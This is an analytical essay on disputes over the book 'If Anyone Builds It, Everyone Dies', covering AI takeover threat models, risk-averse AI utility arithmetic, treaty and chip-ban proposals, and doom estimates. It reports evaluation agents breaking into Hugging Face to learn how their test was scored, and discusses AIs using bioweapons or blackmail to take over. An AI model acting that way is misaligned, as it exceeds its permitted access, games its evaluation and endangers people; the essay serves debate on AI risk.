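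Pressman complained in the comments that he had deliberately not dwelt on his disagreement with the book, and that Mowshowitz's reply was angrier than those he gave to much worse critics. Mowshowitz conceded that his reply "was a miss in at least some ways, which is on me". He had read some remarks as central that Pressman considered minor, and he admitted that he had mostly stopped trying to work out what Pressman meant after a first attempt failed. Pressman said he had mostly not written his case down because he wanted to be able to state it rigorously first, so neither man set out the argument about value loading in writing.

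Mowshowitz himself says only that everyone would "probably" die, and much of his doubt comes from Janus, whose proposal to improve on Claude Opus 3 grew out of an argument with Yudkowsky. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, had said that giving a superintelligence a fixed goal is like setting off a bomb, and that its goals should be stable but not fixed. Yudkowsky answered that this only moves the difficulty from choosing the goals to choosing the standard for revising them, and that if the AI's makers get that standard wrong, the AI won't let them fix it.

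Janus thinks the standard, which Mowshowitz calls the meta-target, may be easier to hit than Yudkowsky believes. An AI that mostly wants to be what its makers should have asked for, but is slightly wrong about what that is, would have a reason to notice and correct its mistake. Janus describes this as a basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom wherever it is released. The makers would still have to get the AI into the basin on the first try, but they would not need to specify every value exactly.

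She told Yudkowsky that his pessimism was reasonable to begin with, but that evidence from recent models had changed her mind. She calls the effect "grace" because she does not understand it intellectually, and she doubts anyone understands it much better. Mowshowitz never says what the evidence is. His hope therefore rests on a method that its chief advocate cannot explain, which is enough to justify adding "probably" to the book's conclusion but not much more optimism.

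MacAskill proposed risk aversion as a fallback in case an AI's values come out wrong. A risk-averse superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips would prefer a guaranteed amount of resources to an even chance of twice as much or nothing. It might therefore choose a steady salary over a gamble on taking over the world, because humans would shut it off if it failed. Mowshowitz called this "at best deeply confused" and asked whether humans are risk-averse, presumably because some of them seize power anyway.

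*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, interprets the same fact in the opposite way. According to the paper, people are mostly risk-averse, and this is plausibly a large part of why they so rarely try to take over the world. The paper gives an imaginary AI the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. Utility rises quickly at first, then levels off just below 1, so owning the universe is worth hardly more to this AI than having a thousand dollars.

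Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and humans have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. Rebelling is then worth about 0.50 to it, and cooperating for x dollars is worth 0.51 × u(x), where u(x) is the value it places on x dollars. It prefers to cooperate once the payment exceeds about $394, or roughly ten cents a day at the interest rate the paper assumes. An AI without this aversion to risk would want more than half the universe in exchange for cooperating.

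But if the same AI put its chance of winning at 52%, no payment would be large enough, because cooperating can never be worth more than 0.51. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that the scheme fails for AIs that are nearly certain of winning. The scheme is meant for earlier, weaker AIs, which people might pay to admit that they are misaligned or to do safety research. So Mowshowitz was too quick to call the idea confused, but it offers little protection against the superintelligence that he and the book describe. Developers would also have to train AIs to be risk-averse. The paper argues that risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately, which makes this a more modest task than instilling human values.

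### Does the story multiply improbabilities?

Marcus finds it improbable that AIs would decide to build biological weapons and blackmail everyone in their way, that everyone would give in, and that the authorities would notice nothing. Mowshowitz's reply about forking paths can apply to each step as well as to the whole plan.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a takeover needs five steps, and an attempt at any of them has a 50% chance of working. With one attempt at each step, the plan succeeds about 3% of the time. If the AI instead gets four independent attempts at each step, each still with a 50% chance, all four fail only one time in sixteen. Each step then succeeds about 94% of the time, and the plan about 72%.

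The attempts may not be independent, however. Four designs for an engineered disease might all fail for lack of the same laboratory data, the kind of obstacle Collier had in mind. If the attempts at just one of the five steps all succeed or all fail together, the total drops to about 39%. A failed attempt might also alert people and make the next one harder. Marcus makes a similar point when he quotes the Prussian general Moltke on plans not surviving contact with the enemy.

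But the 3% figure is also correct only if the steps are independent. An AI clever enough to manage the first step is more likely to manage the second, so multiplying the separate probabilities understates the chance of the whole chain. Marcus is therefore wrong to treat the length of the story as a refutation, though Mowshowitz's forking paths don't by themselves make success likely. The AI's chance of success depends on how capable it is and on what people do when they notice it.

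Mowshowitz expects them to do very little. He thinks that anyone who imagines the server farms being shut down at the first sign of trouble has not paid enough attention to the world in 2025. Marcus's broader point is that an AI might win a conflict with humanity but would not be sure to. Mowshowitz replies that he has covered such objections many times and is very confident they are wrong. His better argument is that Marcus accepts a large chance of the AI winning, and that this is reason enough not to build it. That is a good practical answer, but it defends a weaker claim than "everyone probably dies".

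A reader of the second roundup argued that a superintelligence would run on chips that wear out, and that replacing them takes a worldwide supply chain and the knowledge of tens of millions of people. Killing those people would therefore be insane, though the reader still thought humans might lose control. Mowshowitz's case assumes that the AI could eventually build machines to do this work. If so, its dependence on people would delay their deaths but not prevent them, and people could live for a long time under an AI they could not remove.

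Another reader noticed how often Mowshowitz says that the book does not rely on whatever a critic has attacked, and asked what it does rely on. The three premises he wrote out for Marcus come closest to an answer. They mention neither an intelligence explosion nor any particular plan for taking over, so his case would survive losing the argument about Sable. Losing the argument about weaker AIs would hurt it more, because his third premise says that a mistake can't be fixed once a superintelligence exists, and people would have to learn how to avoid that mistake from the systems that come before it.

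## The dispute over certainty and a global ban

### The terms

Under the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, signatories would gather all the computing power that could train or run such systems into places where observers from several countries could monitor it. It would be illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024, the chips that do most of the computing for AI, without international monitoring. Collier's review notes that companies use tens of thousands of GPUs to train a frontier model. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows how many chips would be dangerous, so they prefer to guess low. Mowshowitz first thought the number sounded insane, but he treats it as something to negotiate once people accept the principle.

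The treaty would also outlaw publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. Without this ban, the chip limit would have little effect, because a better algorithm lets the same eight chips do more.

"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" then describes a nuclear power that dismisses the danger and starts building a large datacenter. The other powers would first explain that the datacenter frightens them, ask the country to stop, and invite it to join the treaty on equal terms. If it refused, they would destroy the datacenter by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrikes, even under threat of nuclear retaliation. Mowshowitz says this is how any treaty works in the end, but that claim is too hasty because the country in the example never signed the treaty.

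### What Mowshowitz endorses

Mowshowitz says he is not "biting these bullets". He wants groundwork for a possible later treaty, more transparency from AI companies, and enough expertise inside government to tell when a treaty is necessary and what form it should take.

Elsewhere in the review, however, he says the "first best solution" is for everyone to coordinate so that nobody tries to build superintelligence until the world is much better prepared. That would seem to require some kind of ban. The most coherent reading is that he and the authors differ mainly about timing and how strict the rules must be. They want to halt development now, while he wants to create the ability to halt it now and decide later whether to use it. The authors also ask for this as a fallback, urging politicians who are not fully persuaded to at least make a later halt possible.

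Mowshowitz himself warns about growing dependence on AI. This is a reason not to wait, because a government that waits for clear evidence may get it too late.

### How sure does anyone need to be?

People in this dispute have given very different estimates of the danger. Mowshowitz reports the authors' odds in his first roundup. Scott Alexander guesses at MIRI's estimate in his review of the book and describes the range of opinion among most people in AI safety, himself included. MacAskill gave his figure in a later comment defending his review, and the writer Nostream gave one in a post that Mowshowitz discusses in the second roundup. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave his a year later in a message quoted in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026).

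| Whose estimate | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, as Mowshowitz reports | 0.5–2% | Humanity survives |
| MIRI, as Alexander guesses | 95–99% | AI wipes out humanity |
| Mowshowitz | "probably", with no figure | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions |
| Most people in AI safety, as Alexander describes them | "5 or 15 or 30 percent" | AI turns against humanity catastrophically |
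| Nostream | 10–20% | Existential risk from AI |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| MacAskill | 1–10% | Existential risk from AI, depending on the definition |

Some of these figures differ more than the opinions behind them. Mowshowitz's "probably" applies only if somebody builds superintelligence, while Hubinger's figure also includes the chance that nobody builds it in time. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of superintelligence within a decade, and a 60% chance that it would kill everyone if built, agrees with Mowshowitz but puts the risk over the decade at only 18%. An AI takeover might also leave survivors, so the same person's estimate for takeover can be higher than their estimate for extinction.

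Mowshowitz thinks the authors' confidence, which he puts at about 98%, is extreme. But he finds 98% "a lot less absurd than 2%", and says that asking people to think for a minute should be enough to rebut confidence in a good outcome. MacAskill's range includes the 2% that Mowshowitz calls absurd, if it applies to a superintelligence built soon.

As he told Marcus, though, the decision does not depend on such confidence. He writes that even if he shared Nostream's beliefs, he would want people to hold off on building superintelligence for a while, if there were a way to do so. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and no ordinary project could go ahead with that risk.

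Collier and Shlegeris accept that the risk is serious, but they object that the book puts it far higher than 10%. Collier says that the chip limits follow from a very specific set of beliefs, so a reader cannot dismiss the details and keep the policy. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris calls the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, and suggests skipping the third. He expects the years before superintelligence to offer many chances to reduce the risk, and would focus most of the effort on that period.

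Shlegeris later argued the point with Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Bensinger said that MIRI cared overwhelmingly more about agreement on slowing down and monitoring chips than about whether the risk was 20–50% or much worse. Shlegeris agreed that these weaker claims mattered most for decisions, but said that the authors had chosen to centre their book on a much stronger claim and that critics could reasonably respond to it.

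Confidence also matters more to the case for a ban than Mowshowitz allows. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* points out that someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain may not worry much about a remedy making things worse, but someone who puts the risk anywhere between 10% and 90% certainly should. Suppose two people agree that nobody should build superintelligence, but one puts the risk of disaster at 98% and the other at 15%. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a ban has a 20% chance of working, which would cut the risk to 5%, and an 80% chance of backfiring, which would add ten percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%. The first person should support the ban, because it lowers the risk to 81%, and the second should oppose it, because it raises the risk to 21%.

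### Asking for what nobody will grant

MacAskill thinks the ban is extremely unlikely to happen and could do harm if governments carried it out badly. Stopping the leading companies would let others catch up, so more companies would be competing if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment. He also says the proposal distracts from technical and political measures that people could already be putting into practice.

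Some readers took this as opposition to any government control of AI. MacAskill then clarified that he favours monitoring computing power and had worded one sentence about it poorly. He also thinks the option of slowing AI down later would be extremely valuable, and he wants to try everything that helps a little, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He goes back and forth on whether to slow AI down now, but at the time he leaned towards thinking a speed-up would be mildly good, partly because society would recognise the problem earlier.

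MacAskill's evidence that the ban distracts people is a conversation with someone who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety. This person took the risk very seriously but assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which they thought was a dumb idea that would never happen. MacAskill guesses that an earlier article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was a big factor. One conversation and a guess are weak evidence, but the anecdote isn't trivial given the amount of money involved.

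Mowshowitz answered the complaint that a ban is unlikely with "Well, not with that attitude." He thinks people who believe a ban is necessary should say so. Another critic, Nomads Vagabonds, argued that anybody expecting an apocalypse should compromise and propose only policies inside the Overton window, the range that politicians currently treat as acceptable. Mowshowitz replied that compromise makes sense only if it would help. For example, a party that gives up some of its programme to win an election still gets a lot from winning. Yudkowsky and Soares think the acceptable measures would barely change humanity's chances, so on their view a small chance of a full ban is worth more.

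This is a good defence of the authors' honesty, but it leaves open whether they are right about smaller measures. Mowshowitz does not think they are. He believes smaller measures can make a bigger difference, and says people who agree with him should try to get them while noting that they would support the larger request. His advice to voice that support is hard to reconcile with his own refusal to endorse the ban. He also cites the abolition of slavery and the imposition of Communism as radical demands that succeeded, but does not count the radical demands that failed.

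*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes a lesser measure than a global ban. AI companies would regularly disclose what they use their computing power for, and an independent auditor would check. The companies would then shift much of that computing power from improving AI to serving customers and doing safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the share used for improving AI at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover, and want to use the year to put a more durable policy in place. If they are right, the smaller measure is useful mainly because it allows time for a larger one, which partly supports both MacAskill's position and the book's.

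Michael Nielsen, who gave the book five stars on Goodreads, argued that even a perfect solution to alignment would not be enough, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers would still be extremely destabilising at best and fatal at worst. Mowshowitz agrees that this is a serious problem and worries about it a lot, but he thinks the book's authors would consider an obedient superintelligence a good problem to have. He says Nielsen's point strengthens the case against building superintelligence. It also complicates the case for a ban, because a treaty that ended once researchers had solved alignment would no longer be in force when the danger Nielsen describes began.

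### Chips, garages and the Online Safety Act

Mowshowitz thinks monitoring would be feasible for whatever hardware people chose to watch, "if everyone involved wanted to do this". But a treaty needs monitoring because some members may want to cheat, so that condition assumes away most of the difficulty.

There are reasons to think he is partly right. A talk by MIRI's Aaron Scher, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares a treaty on AI with the agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and with the Montreal Protocol, which banned ozone-depleting chemicals. Scher uses these to show that governments have done similar things before, but warns against concluding that an AI treaty would be normal or easy. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes methods that one country could use alone and others that need both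 countries to cooperate.

Monitoring is much more plausible for large datacenters than at the book's threshold. A building with tens of thousands of chips needs a great deal of electricity and is hard to hide, while nine chips fit in a garage. Mowshowitz admits he does not know what to do in the long run about consumer GPUs or people pooling scattered machines, and is betting that someone would find an answer. The book's argument depends on monitoring at the low threshold, where monitoring is least feasible, because, as Collier reads the book, an AI that can improve its own code would make the amount of hardware largely irrelevant.

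Others who want a slowdown would run it differently. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an international deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a call to slow everything down. Under that plan, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, whereas the book proposes making much of that research illegal to publish.

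Mowshowitz claimed that the ban would restrict freedom less than Britain's Online Safety Act. In support, he wrote that the British authorities want people to show ID before they can access the settings on their own Nvidia GPU or read Wikipedia. The commenter who challenged him said, after asking ChatGPT, that he had misdescribed what the law requires.

The commenter was right about the law. The Act puts duties on online services, such as social networks, search engines and pornography sites. It requires age checks for pornography and some other material harmful to children, but it does not require anyone to show ID to read Wikipedia, and it does not regulate who owns computer chips. Mowshowitz could still argue that the Act inconveniences far more people than a ban would, since few people own nine of the most advanced GPUs. But the ban would forbid a whole field of scientific publication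 and back its rules with airstrikes. Whether the ban restricts freedom less depends on whether one counts the people affected or considers how severely it affects them, and Mowshowitz does not say which he means.

### Did people shrug off the warnings?

Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that everyone already tends to shrug at major warning signs. Another major warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

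In early September, Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped for voluntary slowdowns and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, identifies the break-in as the incident that prompted Amodei's essay. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei in a reply quoted by Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*. By early October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll that josefely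 cites.

Governments have done less. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. That month, the UN Secretary-General called for a global framework within a year. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but The Next Web reported that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed.

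Even people who want to slow AI down disagree about what that means. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects some attempt at a slowdown but complains that nobody knows how it would work. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland and his colleagues instead want to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

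Mowshowitz was wrong to expect indifference, but so far he has been right that alarm would not produce a coordinated response, which matters more to his argument. However, five months is a short time to agree on a treaty. The break-in was also easier to respond to than the situation in the book, where the escaped AI hides and works to prevent a reaction.

The incident has revived the idea of a unilateral pause, which Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 would not help. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, still rejects the idea that companies must stop alone whatever their rivals do. He thinks a global pause offers the best chance of survival, but wants the more careful companies to keep their lead so they can use it for alignment research if a global pause fails. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could pause conditionally, move its staff to alignment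 and products, and resume training if nobody followed. This would limit the damage from a failed pause, the usual objection to stopping alone, but it would work only if rivals believed the pause was real.

Mowshowitz's own proposals have become more specific since his 2025 call for stronger government oversight. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2 December 2026), he argues that American states must stay free to regulate frontier AI, and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause, although liability alone is not enough. He also supports three bills on chips, though he admits he has not read them in full. He calls even the safety standard Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate". A person could hold all of these positions without accepting the book's ban.
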